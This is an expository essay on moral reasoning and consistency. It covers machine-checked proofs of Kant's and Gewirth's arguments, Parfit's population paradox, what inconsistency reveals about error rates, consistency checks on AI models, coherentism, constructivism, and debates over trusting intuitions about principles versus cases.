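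Hare tried again in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that to fully understand a victim's suffering, a person must come to want, as strongly as the victim does, not to suffer it herself if she were in the victim's place. The Nazi would then have to weigh his ideal against the preferences of everyone he wants to kill, and it is hard to believe the ideal would outweigh them. Hare accepted that in principle it could, if someone held it intensely enough, but he didn't expect to meet such a person. If he was right not to expect it, that is because of how strongly people actually want things. Someone who doubts that understanding a desire means acquiring it can also reject the argument's first step.

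### The machine-checked versions

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions and axioms the user has entered. Because it rejects any step that doesn't follow, it exposes premises that a philosopher writing in prose can rely on without noticing. Singh wrote her version of Kant's test in a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used for Gewirth's argument.

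Singh added about 100 lines of code to an existing logic of obligation, including the Formula of Universal Law on Korsgaard's practical reading. She used Nitpick, a program that searches for counterexamples, to confirm that the Formula doesn't follow from the logic of obligation alone, so she added it as an axiom. Nitpick then found a model in which all the axioms hold, so they are at least consistent with each other. She also had to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", because the Formula led to contradictions if it covered them.

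To prove that lying is wrong, she supplied a definition and a fact. She defined a lie as knowingly uttering a falsehood for a goal that requires someone to believe it. The fact, which she calls the convention of trust, is that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. Isabelle derives the prohibition on lying from these and some technical assumptions. Jokes turn out to be permissible, because the goal of a joke doesn't depend on anyone believing it.

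Singh's other example is a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Korsgaard had argued that a person may lie to him, since he is concealing his own plans and is therefore a liar himself. Singh entered three of this argument's assumptions about what people believe. Isabelle proves that the lie is permissible, but according to a comment in the code, the three assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition and the proof doesn't use them. The verdict matches Korsgaard's without reproducing her reasons. Singh also tested her system against eight properties that she thought a Kantian theory should have, such as being able to prohibit violence. She says she drew these tests from the philosophical literature and moral intuition.

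Olson's proofs, which are on paper, show how much can depend on the exact wording of a fact. In his version of the false promise, Karli lies to her friend Jan to get money for travelling. He supplies three facts: somebody else also wants money to travel, a promise gets Karli money only if the other person believes it, and people believe promises only if nobody breaks them. As Olson writes the third fact in symbols, a single false promise anywhere would end all belief in promises. Karli's own lie would then defeat her purpose, so the contradiction follows before anyone universalises her maxim. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies in real life, and says that the logic will need ways to express "few" and "most".

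Fuenmayor and Benzmüller published their first computer proof of Gewirth's principle in October 2018. It showed that each agent must claim the right for herself. In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger result, that each agent must accept that all agents have it. A standard laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. But the proof didn't go through with Gewirth's stated premises alone. Their commented code, *Theory GewirthArgument*, shows what they added to get from necessary goods to rights:

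- If an agent regards something as good for herself almost by definition, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
- Someone is interfering with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is not possible.

With these additions, the disputed step is short. My freedom and well-being ought to be the case, so they ought to be possible. It therefore ought to be the case that nobody interferes with them, which is how the code defines a right. The third addition is odd, because it implies that if a landslide leaves a woman with no chance of well-being, somebody must be interfering with her.

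Most of the argument's moral content comes from the first added axiom. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller introduce its obligation as instrumental, like a chess player's obligation to protect her queen. One line later in the proof, they describe it in a comment as an obligation directed at others, and the notation doesn't show whose purposes it serves. The axiom also applies to every agent. A ruthless person could agree that she ought to pursue her own necessary goods but deny that her rivals' necessary goods ought to be secured. She would be rejecting the axiom without contradicting herself. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the axiom the weakest premise they could find that makes the argument work.

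Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used Nitpick to check that their axioms are consistent, and it found a model with two possible worlds and only one individual, so the model contains nobody else for that individual to respect. This rules out the possibility that the proof succeeds only because its premises contradict each other. It doesn't show that the premises are true, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they did not set out to defend Gewirth's theory.

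According to *Safety without alignment* (2023), if Gewirth's argument is sound, his principle binds any human or artificial general intelligence that can reason and act with a purpose, and the computer proof offers a clear path towards machines "endowed with morality". But as far as the proof shows, a machine that didn't accept the added axioms could reject the principle and remain consistent.

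## What does passing or failing a consistency test show about truth?

A machine can be consistent and still be wrong to accept or reject Gewirth's principle, because the right answer depends on whether every agent has the rights he described. Failing a consistency test is more informative than passing one, because it guarantees that there is a mistake somewhere.

### Four claims about population

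Philosophers have known about Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox for about forty years and still disagree about how to resolve it. It concerns the enormous, barely happy world from the earlier examples. Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that such a world would be better than a smaller, flourishing one. *The Population Paradox* (2005) reduces the paradox to three claims, which are the first three below, slightly reworded. The contradiction also needs the fourth, which is so natural that it is easy to leave out.

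1. A moderately large population of flourishing people is better than a huge population whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make things worse.
3. Greatly benefiting someone who is worse off, at a smaller cost to someone who is better off, makes things better.
4. If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

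Some invented numbers show how they clash. Suppose ten billion people live at a welfare level of 100, where a life at 0 is no longer worth living, and 990 billion people are added at a level of 0.1. This harms nobody and the new lives are just worth living, so the enlarged world is no worse than the original. Each of the original people then gives up about one point to each of 99 newcomers, and every such transfer lifts a newcomer from 0.1 to 2. The newcomer gains about twice what the better-off person loses, so each transfer is an improvement. The final world, with a trillion people at a level of 2, is therefore better than the enlarged one. If the original world were better than the final one, it would also be better than the enlarged one, which contradicts the first step.

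A person can resolve the contradiction by giving up any of the four claims. Michael Huemer gives up the first. Others deny that it is harmless to add people with very poor lives, and Larry Temkin has questioned whether A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Arrhenius, Ryberg and Tännsjö (2006) observe in *The repugnant conclusion* that it has been surprisingly difficult to avoid Parfit's conclusion without accepting something equally counterintuitive.

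Logic doesn't determine which claim to drop, but it does limit how confident anyone can be in all four. At least one must be false, and the chance of that can't be greater than the sum of the four separate chances of being false. That sum must therefore be at least 100%, and the average at least 25%. Someone who is 90% sure of each claim is too confident, because her four chances add up to only 40%. She could be 99% sure of three claims, but then at most 3% sure of the fourth.

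The more claims it takes to produce a contradiction, the less the contradiction counts against each one. The conflict between the dog owner's principle and farmers' freedom involved three claims. At least one had to be false, so their average chance of being false was at least one in three. If a philosopher derives a contradiction from fifty claims, that average may be as low as 2%. An inconsistency in a large moral theory is therefore a weak reason to reject any particular part of it.

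### How much error does inconsistency reveal?

Suppose a member of a hospital ethics committee reviews 100 pairs of cases and decides for each case whether the doctors may go ahead. The two cases in a pair differ only in the patient's name, so they have the same correct answer. In 20 of the pairs, she gives the two cases different answers.

In each of those 20 pairs, exactly one answer is wrong, which makes 20 errors. In the other 80 pairs her answers match, so they are either both right or both wrong, and the test doesn't show which. Those pairs contain between 0 and 160 errors. In total, between 20 and 180 of her 200 verdicts are wrong, an error rate between 10% and 90%.

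The same reasoning works for any number of pairs. If she judges a fraction *v* of them inconsistently, her error rate lies between *v*/2 and 1 − *v*/2.

| Pairs judged inconsistently | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The range of her possible error rates widens as she becomes more consistent. If she contradicted herself in every pair, she would be wrong exactly half the time, but if she never contradicted herself, she might always be right or always be wrong.

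She also doesn't become more accurate just by removing contradictions. Suppose she tosses a coin for each of the 20 inconsistent pairs and gives both cases the answer the coin picks. Her answers are now consistent, but about ten of those pairs will contain two errors and the rest none, so she should still expect 20 errors. To do better, she needs evidence about which of her two answers was right.

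The bounds assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, yes or no, and that she answers all of them. They cover only these 200 verdicts, unless the pairs are a fair sample of the questions she usually faces. They also assume that the two cases in a pair have the same correct answer, which is the assumption most likely to be false. It is safe enough when only a patient's name changes, but in ethics the claim that two cases are alike is often itself a moral claim, and it can be wrong. Suppose each pair consists of a dog and a pig in the same kind of cage, and in 20 of the pairs the dog's bond with its owner makes a moral difference. If those are the 20 pairs she judged differently, she may have made no mistakes.

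Further assumptions can narrow the range. If she is equally likely to be wrong about every case, and her errors within a pair are independent, then an error rate of *e* makes a fraction 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the pairs inconsistent. With 20% of pairs inconsistent, her error rate would be about 11% or about 89%. Choosing the lower figure requires assuming that she does better than chance. Her errors are also unlikely to be independent, since she probably judges both cases in a pair by the same principle, and a bad principle would make both answers wrong.

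### Testing where nobody knows the answers

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses consistency to find mistakes in AI models on questions where people can't check the answers. In one example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, we can tell before the tournament starts that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

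Fluri and colleagues' main experiment tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human and rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). They took 200,000 positions without pawns and rotated or reflected the board, which makes no difference to who should win. The program's rating changed by more than 0.05 in about 20% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then a 0% chance after Black played the move it had recommended. Even an amateur can see that one of those ratings is badly wrong.

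A single violation shows that a model is inconsistent, but proving that there are none is usually hard. When Fluri and colleagues searched for positions likely to cause failures instead of sampling at random, they found up to nine times as many failures. Similarly, a person who has compared her verdicts on a dozen convenient cases may not have looked where the contradictions are.

The chess program failed a few consistency checks, but its wins show that it is a good player. Passing the checks couldn't have shown this, because a program that rated every position as a draw would pass all the ones Fluri and colleagues used and still be useless. Ethics has no equivalent of winning games, so a view that passes every check could be right, or it could be as useless as that program.

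Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists even if nobody knows it, and that the rules connecting the answers are beyond dispute. The rules of chess guarantee that reflecting a board without pawns doesn't change how good the position is for each player. Moral checks rarely have such a guarantee. In a legal test, Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes favoured bail for a suspect only after they had added a crime to his record. Even this check relies on the premise that an extra crime is never a reason for bail.

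### Coherent and wrong

Many incompatible views can pass the same consistency test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls this the alternative systems objection. For any coherent system of beliefs, there could be equally coherent systems that contradict it. If coherence were enough to justify a belief, a person could justify almost any belief by choosing other beliefs that cohere with it.

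Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain as other people do, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* distinguishes two versions of the story. In one, as *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, the man's preferences change at midnight, when the Tuesday arrives, and he bitterly regrets having scheduled an operation for that day. His earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. So he may be consistent at every moment but not over his life, and a test of what he thinks today wouldn't reveal the inconsistency.

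Street also discusses a more alarming figure, borrowed from the philosopher Allan Gibbard: a Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the relevant facts, makes no errors in reasoning, and has no other wishes that cruelty could frustrate. Street calls people like this "ideally coherent eccentrics". Hare's fanatic had to accept that his ideal might require his own death, but Caligula needn't, because he doesn't claim that anyone else ought to do as he does.

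Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath used a similar example against reflective equilibrium in 2010. John Rawls, who made the method famous, wanted people to start from considered judgements, which they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. But those conditions don't restrict what a person judges, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reflective equilibrium notes. Someone could calmly and confidently judge that people are morally required to kill at random, and if she adjusts her principles to fit, she may reach an equilibrium that still requires it. Kelly and McGrath considered admitting only starting judgements that are already justified. This would exclude her judgement, but then something other than the search for equilibrium has to explain which judgements are justified.

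Defenders of the method reply that she would have to test her view against every serious principle and argument she could find, as well as against the rest of her beliefs, and that very few people could hold on to such a view through all that. They also say that any standard for excluding judgements in advance would be a piece of theory, which the process ought to examine like everything else. *Reflective equilibrium is enough*, a direct reply to Kelly and McGrath, argues against preselecting judgements. Finally, they compare her with a scientist who follows scientific procedure but reaches absurd results because he is so committed to creationism, and nobody blames the procedure for those results.

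The comparison with science is the least convincing of these replies. A creationist may dig up fossils he can't explain, whatever he believed beforehand. The random killer's view is challenged only if it conflicts with some of her other judgements, and in the example it doesn't. Richard Brandt made the general point in 1979, when he complained that nobody had given a reason to think that the more strongly a person believes a moral claim, the more credible it is.

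Many philosophers therefore accept that the starting judgements need some credibility of their own. Catherine Elgin's version of reflective equilibrium gives a presumption in favour of commitments that are tenable at the start, since a view might be coherent only because its holder has carefully ignored everything that counts against it. Baumberger and Brun go further by defining reflective equilibrium so that a person is in it only if enough of her final commitments have some credibility apart from how well they fit together. This requirement excludes coherent fictions, but she must still show that her moral judgements have that credibility.

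### When is agreement evidence?

Coherence can still strengthen the credibility of beliefs that already have some. The simplest example is agreement among several people.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that keeping sows in narrow stalls is wrong. The dog owner, a retired farmer and a monk each think about it, without influencing one another, and conclude that it is wrong. Each is 70% reliable, meaning they have a 70% chance of judging the practice wrong if it is wrong and a 30% chance if it isn't.

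If the stalls are wrong, the chance that all three judges say so is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. If the stalls are fine, the chance that all three call them wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. Since both possibilities were equally likely at the start, the probability that the stalls are wrong is now 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%, compared with 70% if only one judge had called them wrong.

The judges' agreement makes it more likely that the stalls are wrong only if the judges are more reliable than chance. If each is 50% reliable, they are equally likely to agree whether or not the stalls are wrong, so the probability stays at 50%. If each is 40% reliable, it falls to about 23%, because agreement among people who are usually wrong is evidence against what they agree on. The starting probability also matters. If it were only 10%, agreement among three judges who are each 70% reliable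 would raise it to about 59%.

Agreement is also weaker evidence if the judges may have copied their answers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all three took their view from a single source that is 70% reliable. If all three say "wrong", the probability that they are right is about 76%, compared with 93% if they certainly didn't copy and 70% if they certainly did. Judges who copy always agree, whereas independent judges often don't, so their agreement raises the chance that they copied from 50% to about 73%. This is why the probability is below the midpoint of about 82%.

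People can copy in this sense without cheating, since growing up with the same religion or reading the same philosophers can give them a shared source. A common evolutionary history could also give the whole species the same bias.

The problem is worse among one person's own beliefs. If the dog owner arrived at her principle about suffering by thinking about her dog, then the principle and her verdicts on her dog, a stray and a neighbour's cat are not four independent supports for the same view, though she may feel that they are. To avoid counting the same judgement twice, Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method further, proposed that a background theory supports a moral principle only if the theory rests on something other than the judgements the principle already fits. If her only reason for believing that animals have a right not to suffer is that the cages upset her, she can't use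 that right as further support for condemning the cages.

Philosophers who think that coherence is powerful evidence often have a different kind of agreement in mind. In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis described several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. If they were all making it up, their agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence, because each could have told so many other stories. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each of three independent witnesses has only a 40% chance of naming the right one, with errors spread evenly over the other nine. If all three name John, the probability that he did it is 96%. On a yes-or-no question, by contrast, agreement among judges who are each 40% reliable makes the shared answer less likely to be true.

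Moral questions often have only two or three possible answers, so two people who are both wrong will often agree by chance. A detailed moral theory gives them more ways to differ, so it would be more impressive if two people who had never met arrived at the same one. Even then, if the same self-interest or prejudice biased them both the same way, their errors wouldn't be spread evenly like the false witnesses' guesses.

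### Can coherence create credibility?

Lewis thought that the witnesses need at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that they don't, and that if independent witnesses agree closely enough, the best explanation will eventually be that they are telling the truth. If BonJour was right, someone could answer Brandt without first showing that moral judgements have any credibility of their own.

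Erik Olsson showed in 2002 that, on the usual way of stating the question in terms of probability, Lewis was right. Huemer had given the first such argument in 1997. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the proof uses two conditions:

- Once it is settled whether the claim is true, knowing what one witness said tells you nothing more about what the other will say.
- Hearing either witness alone doesn't change the probability of the claim.

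If two witnesses are independent and neither report alone changes the probability of a claim, hearing both doesn't change it either. For example, a million judges who are each 50% reliable would do no better than three. If each report does raise the probability a little, two independent reports raise it more than one. So coherence can strengthen credibility only when the individual reports already have some.

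Huemer later decided that his argument had used the wrong conditions. In 2011 he proposed that a witness lacks credibility if her report doesn't change the probability of what she reports when the other witness fails to support it. He also proposed that the witnesses are independent, roughly, if, given the first report, the second witness is more likely to agree when the report is true than when it is false. Under these conditions, agreement raises the probability that the report is true. But the conditions also imply that a single report raises that probability before anyone knows whether the second witness will agree. Huemer's witnesses therefore had some credibility in the ordinary sense, and a sceptic about moral judgement need not grant moral judgements even that much.

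### More coherent but less probable

Even if a person's moral judgements have some credibility, she cannot reliably infer that the more coherent of two moral theories is more likely to be true.

People often make a view more coherent by adding to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being told that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety can't fly. Adding that Tweety is a penguin makes the claims fit together better, but without new evidence, the three claims can't be more likely to all be true than the first two, because the third could also be wrong. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued on these grounds in 1994 that coherence doesn't lead to truth. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that if two witnesses made the first two claims and a third reports that Tweety is a penguin, that report is itself evidence, so the larger set can be more probable than the smaller set was before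 the report. But the dog owner may have no such evidence when she adds a clause about consent to her principle because it neatly explains why the tattoo is fine. If the clause doesn't appeal to her on its own, she has made her view more coherent without adding evidence for it.

A second reason is that the effect of coherence depends on how reliable the witnesses are, even when they are independent and credible. Suppose two witnesses both name John as the thief. Each either knows who did it or picks a suspect at random, and all suspects are equally likely to be guilty before the witnesses testify. The probability that John did it is then as follows.

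| How often each witness knows | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 90% | 93% |
| A tenth of the time | 60% | 33% |

When witnesses agree on one suspect out of ten, their agreement is more striking than agreement on one out of two, and some measures of coherence score it higher for that reason. If the witnesses are good, the more striking agreement is also more likely to be correct. If they are poor, it is much less likely to be correct, because the suspect they name was unlikely to be guilty to start with and their testimony is too weak to make up for that. A measure that ranked the two agreements the other way round would be wrong when the witnesses are good. A measure can avoid both errors only by giving the two agreements the same score, and then it doesn't show which is more probable.

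Olsson proved in 2005 that this problem is general. If a measure scores two witnesses' agreement differently depending on how probable the claim was beforehand, then at some level of reliability the higher score goes with the lower probability of truth.

One could object that the comparison is unfair because John was more likely to be guilty in one case than in the other before anyone spoke. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had already avoided this problem in 2003 by using sets of three claims that were equally likely to be all true beforehand. A similar example, with numbers that aren't theirs, involves two moral theories that make three claims each. In both theories, all three claims have a 10% chance of being true together.

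- In the **all-or-nothing theory**, there is an 80% chance that all three claims are false and a 10% chance that exactly one is.
- In the **mixed theory**, there is a 90% chance that exactly two claims are false.

Three independent judges now endorse the three claims of each theory, one claim per judge. If a judge is twice as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one, the all-or-nothing theory is 40% likely to be entirely true and the mixed theory only 31%. If a judge is twenty times as likely to endorse a true claim, the all-or-nothing theory is 95% likely to be entirely true and the mixed theory 98%. Very good judges might still make a single mistake, and only the all-or-nothing theory could have exactly one false claim. Poor judges could easily make the two mistakes needed to endorse a mixed theory with two false claims.

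Whichever theory is more coherent on a given measure, there is a level of reliability at which that theory is less likely to be true than its rival. To tell whether the more coherent of two real moral theories is more likely to be true, we would therefore need to know roughly how reliable moral judgements are. People who compare theories by their coherence are usually hoping to avoid having to estimate that reliability.

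The theorems show that the more coherent of two sets isn't guaranteed to be the more probable one, but Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that it is in most cases, for almost all the measures of coherence philosophers take seriously. Other philosophers want to hold more things equal before comparing two sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if they hold enough things equal, coherence will lead to truth by definition. Angere's result and the theorems both concern judges who are independent and better than chance, so neither can reassure someone who doubts that moral judgements meet those conditions.

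### If coherence helps to make moral claims true

So far, moral truth has been treated as independent of our judgements. Constructivists think it depends on what people would accept if they reasoned properly from a certain standpoint. On Street's version, a claim about what someone has reason to do is true if it follows from that person's values together with the non-moral facts. Coherence is then part of what makes a moral claim true, although non-moral facts, such as facts about pigs, still matter.

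For a constructivist like Street, Brandt's complaint is much weaker. The truth about what the dog owner should do is built out of her starting values, so they don't have to match an independent moral reality. It also matters less if her judgements share a source. If her reactions to the dog, the stray and the cat all come from one deep concern about suffering, they aren't three independent pieces of evidence, but they may all be correct for her because she has that concern. If somebody else's equally coherent values lead to a different verdict, each verdict may be true for the person who holds it.

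Passing an ordinary consistency test still proves little. A conclusive test would have to cover everything a person values and every relevant fact, and nobody has completed one. The dog owner compares three or four claims at a time. Her principle fitted her verdicts on animals, and a conflict appeared only when her friend asked for a tattoo. So her claims can be consistent with each other and still be wrong by her own standards. The error bounds apply to her as before, with "correct" now meaning that a verdict would survive the full test. A contradiction still shows that at least one of her claims would not survive it.

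Street's constructivism implies that the ideally coherent Caligula has no reason to stop being cruel. Street accepts this, but argues that anyone who fitted the description would be so unlike a human being that the result is less shocking than it sounds. Actual tyrants usually have false beliefs and care about things besides cruelty, so many of them may be mistaken by their own standards. Other people can also have excellent reasons to lock Caligula up. But anyone who thinks Caligula is morally mistaken, and not just dangerous, can't accept this account.

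Some constructivists in Kant's tradition try to avoid the problem by arguing that anyone who acts is committed to valuing other people. Like Gewirth, they would then have to show how what an agent wants for herself leads to what she owes others. Rawls's claims were more modest. According to the encyclopedia's entry on reflective equilibrium, he described the method as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths, and he later claimed objectivity for his theory only for limited political purposes.

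A constructivist also has to decide what to say when a person's values could settle in more than one way. The dog owner might end up either condemning the narrow stalls or accepting them, depending on which claim she revised first, and both results might be stable. A realist could say that one of them is wrong. A constructivist who can appeal only to the owner's values would probably have to say that, for her, there is no truth about the stalls yet.

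## Are intuitions about principles more reliable than intuitions about cases?

The dog owner can make her views consistent by condemning the narrow stalls or by rewriting her principle to exclude pigs. Her choice should depend on whether her intuition that the principle is right deserves more trust than her intuition that the stalls are fine. Philosophers have long disagreed about which kind of intuition to trust, but Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, complains that their choices have looked like "little more than personal preferences". He tries to find a better basis for choosing by asking what makes each kind of intuition go wrong.

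### Biases that push one way

Huemer is a moral realist, so he thinks an intuition can be mistaken however many people share it. He begins with sceptics' objections to moral intuitions. People absorb many intuitions from their culture. Natural selection probably favoured others, such as the belief in special duties to one's own children, because they helped our ancestors leave more descendants. Some intuitions suit the interests of whoever holds them, and strong feelings can distort them, which is why a court wouldn't let a rape victim sit on the jury in a rape trial. Verdicts on cases can also depend on details that look absurd once someone points them out. The philosopher Peter Unger concluded from a long series of imagined accidents that, when the harm is serious, people find it harder to justify changing a moving object's speed than its direction.

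Huemer argues that these biases don't justify distrusting every moral intuition, because each pushes in a particular direction and so can't explain them all. Evolution may well explain why parents put their own children first, but it is much harder to see how it could have biased anyone's view of whether "better than" is transitive, as "taller than" is.

A person can also discover a bias without first settling the moral question. Suppose a man thinks that incest between consenting adults is wrong, and then learns that natural selection gave him this reaction. He has lost a reason for thinking that incest is wrong, though he hasn't learned that it is permissible. Philosophers call this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater. A consistency test can't supply one, because it only compares claims with each other and doesn't show where they came from.

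Huemer therefore recommends relying on a large body of intuitions that fit together. He would distrust those that are peculiar to one culture, make a person's own society look good, favour behaviour likely to spread her genes, or favour her over other people. The dog owner's verdict on the stalls does badly by these standards, since she likes bacon and grew up in a country where farmers keep sows this way. But her horror at a caged dog is also open to suspicion, because she loves dogs and people in some other countries eat them.

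All this assumes that there is a moral truth that biases can lead people away from, and Huemer doubts that anti-realists can make sense of moral bias. A constructivist can to some extent, by calling a reaction biased if the person would reject it after thinking everything through.

The dog owner's principle may seem more reliable than either of her verdicts. Huemer argues that abstract claims arouse less emotion than cases do, and that our distant ancestors probably did too little abstract reasoning for evolution to have shaped intuitions about abstract principles. A culture has clear rules about who may marry whom, but hardly any view on Kant's universalisation test. Huemer compares the claim "Killing deformed human infants is acceptable" with the principle that a creature has no right to anything it is unable to want. Few people get upset about the principle, but Michael Tooley used it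 to defend infanticide, so some who stay calm may not have noticed what it implies.

### Counterexamples that nobody has thought of

Huemer accepts that abstract intuitions have a weakness of their own: people tend to judge a generalisation by the typical examples that come to mind. For instance, it seems obvious that if one event caused another, the second wouldn't have happened without the first. Huemer describes two assassins, Lefty and Righty, who fire at the same man. Lefty's bullet arrives first and causes his death, but Righty's bullet would have killed him anyway if Lefty hadn't fired. Most people give up the generalisation as soon as they hear the story.

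Moral principles fail in the same way. Beckstead (2013) discusses average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average welfare and appeals to those who think quality of life matters more than the number of lives. Derek Parfit asked them to imagine a hell in which everyone suffers terribly, and a second hell with the same people plus many more who suffer slightly less. The second has the higher average, so the theory implies that it is better. People who liked the theory had been thinking about good lives and had not considered terrible ones, just as the dog owner accepted her principle without thinking of painful tattoos.

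Huemer is most critical of principles of middling generality, such as "adultery is wrong". They are specific enough for culture and emotion to bias intuitions about them, and general enough for people to overlook exceptions. One remedy is to say only that adultery is wrong in typical cases, but then the principle doesn't specify which cases are atypical. The dog owner's principle seems to belong in this middle group, so Huemer's argument helps her less than she might have hoped.

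### Principles about how verdicts fit together

Huemer places most trust in what he calls formal intuitions. These limit which verdicts can go together, but don't settle whether any particular thing is good or bad. One of his six examples is the fourth claim in the population paradox, that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Another is that if two acts are each wrong, it is wrong to do both.

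He thinks people accept such principles because they understand what "better" and "wrong" mean, not because they have considered some typical cases. His evidence is how people react to apparent counterexamples. Stuart Rachels described a year of ecstasy, then two years of slightly milder pleasure, then four years of still milder pleasure, and so on, until the pleasure is barely noticeable but lasts an enormously long time. Each stage seems better than the one before, but many people would still prefer the year of ecstasy to the last stage. They call this a paradox, but nobody calls the story of Lefty and Righty one.

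An example from earlier in Huemer's article counts against this test. In the early days of set theory, it seemed obvious that for any clear description there is a set of exactly the things that fit it. But this principle leads to a contradiction when applied to "sets that aren't members of themselves". Mathematicians called that a paradox too, and concluded that the principle was false. The principle still seems true to people who know about the contradiction. So an abstract principle can be false even if it looks like an insight into the nature of a thing and survives everyone's first reaction to a counterexample.

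Formal principles also cannot overturn anything without other judgements. Huemer imagines two acts that affect only two people, here called Ann and Ben.

| | Effect on Ann | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First act | −1 | +2 |
| Second act | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

Many people believe that some ways of harming a person are wrong even if somebody else gains slightly more. If both acts harm in one of these ways, each is wrong, and the formal principle implies that doing both is wrong, even though it leaves Ann and Ben better off. Huemer suggests that we may have to give up the belief about harming, though he grants that its defenders have replies.

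One of those replies is that doing both is wrong. Suppose a surgeon operates on two unconscious patients without asking, and takes from each something that the other needs more. Both wake up healthier, but both could still reasonably complain. The argument therefore needs the judgement that doing both is fine, which is a verdict on a case.

The formal principle also needs careful wording. If two drugs are each poisonous alone but cure a patient when taken together, it seems wrong to give either one and right to give both. Huemer's second version avoids this problem by requiring that the second act be wrong given that the person does the first.

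Some experimental evidence supports trusting one modest kind of general claim. James Andow asked people whether, in the footbridge case, the man's death counted against pushing him, rather than whether pushing him was permissible. *Intuitions about moral relevance* (Dabbagh 2021) reports that changing the order of the cases, or making similar changes in presentation, had little or no effect on the answers, though such changes do affect verdicts about permissibility. In one of Andow's experiments, however, only 72% agreed that the death counted against pushing. Dabbagh suspected that the others thought the question was asking for an overall verdict. When he reworded it to rule this out, about 90% agreed, roughly as many as could work out from two comparisons which of three people was the smallest.

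Steady answers can still be wrong, and people may agree on these claims partly because they rarely settle what to do. A person can accept that one death counts against pushing and that preventing five deaths counts in favour, and still not know whether to push.

### Killing at close range

Peter Singer argues more directly against case judgements. Critics often attack a moral theory by showing that it leads to verdicts most people find unacceptable. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, replies that if those reactions are the "biological residue of our evolutionary history", it isn't clear why they should count for anything. For most of that history, people could kill each other only by means such as hitting, pushing and strangling, and Singer thinks we evolved an immediate horror of such acts but not of newer ones, such as diverting a trolley with a switch. This would explain why so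 many people would divert a trolley towards one person to save five but wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to achieve the same result. In *Should We Trust Our Moral Intuitions* (2007), Singer adds that blowing people up is no better than clubbing them to death.

Singer relied on experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues, who scanned people's brains as they considered about 60 dilemmas. Cases like the footbridge produced more activity in areas linked to emotion, and cases like the switch produced more in areas linked to reasoning. Greene's group also reported that people who approved of close-up harm answered more slowly, as if they first had to overcome an emotional reaction. They took 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 5.0 seconds for people who disapproved.

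According to Berker, in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, the timing result came largely from questions like whether to push an unpleasant boss off a building, which almost everyone quickly rejected. Without those questions, Greene's group found no reliable difference. Berker accepts that the brain scans suggest two kinds of process, but he asks what follows for ethics. He thinks the best version of Singer's argument goes like this:

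1. The reaction against pushing the man responds to how close-up and personal the harm is.
2. How close-up and personal a harm is doesn't matter morally.
3. So the reaction responds to something that doesn't matter morally, and we shouldn't trust it.

The second premise is a moral intuition, which no brain scan could establish. If it is true, the reaction is suspect whether or not it evolved, and whether it comes from emotion or reasoning. Opponents can also use the same argument against people who would push the man, by saying that they ignore something that does matter, such as the fact that he is a separate person and not a container of welfare.

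The first premise is also doubtful. Frances Kamm imagined five people sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can swing them to safety by pushing the turntable, but the turntable will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, even though it is a close-up killing. If people are instead reacting to some subtler feature of the footbridge case, that feature may seem relevant once somebody identifies it.

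Experiments can still help, because people are often wrong about what they are reacting to, and varying the details of a case is a good way to find out. But Singer uses the second premise, a general claim, to overrule a verdict on a case. He therefore assumes that the general intuition is more reliable.

### Greene's rule for unfamiliar problems

In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) argues that cognitive science favours some forms of consequentialism over other moral theories. One rule he proposes is that people should rely less on instinct and more on deliberate reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar, meaning that they have inadequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience of it. Applying this rule doesn't require deciding which features of a case matter. He argues that good instincts about an unfamiliar problem would be "a cognitive miracle", because automatic reactions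 can be good only if trial and error has trained them, through natural selection, a culture's history or a person's own life.

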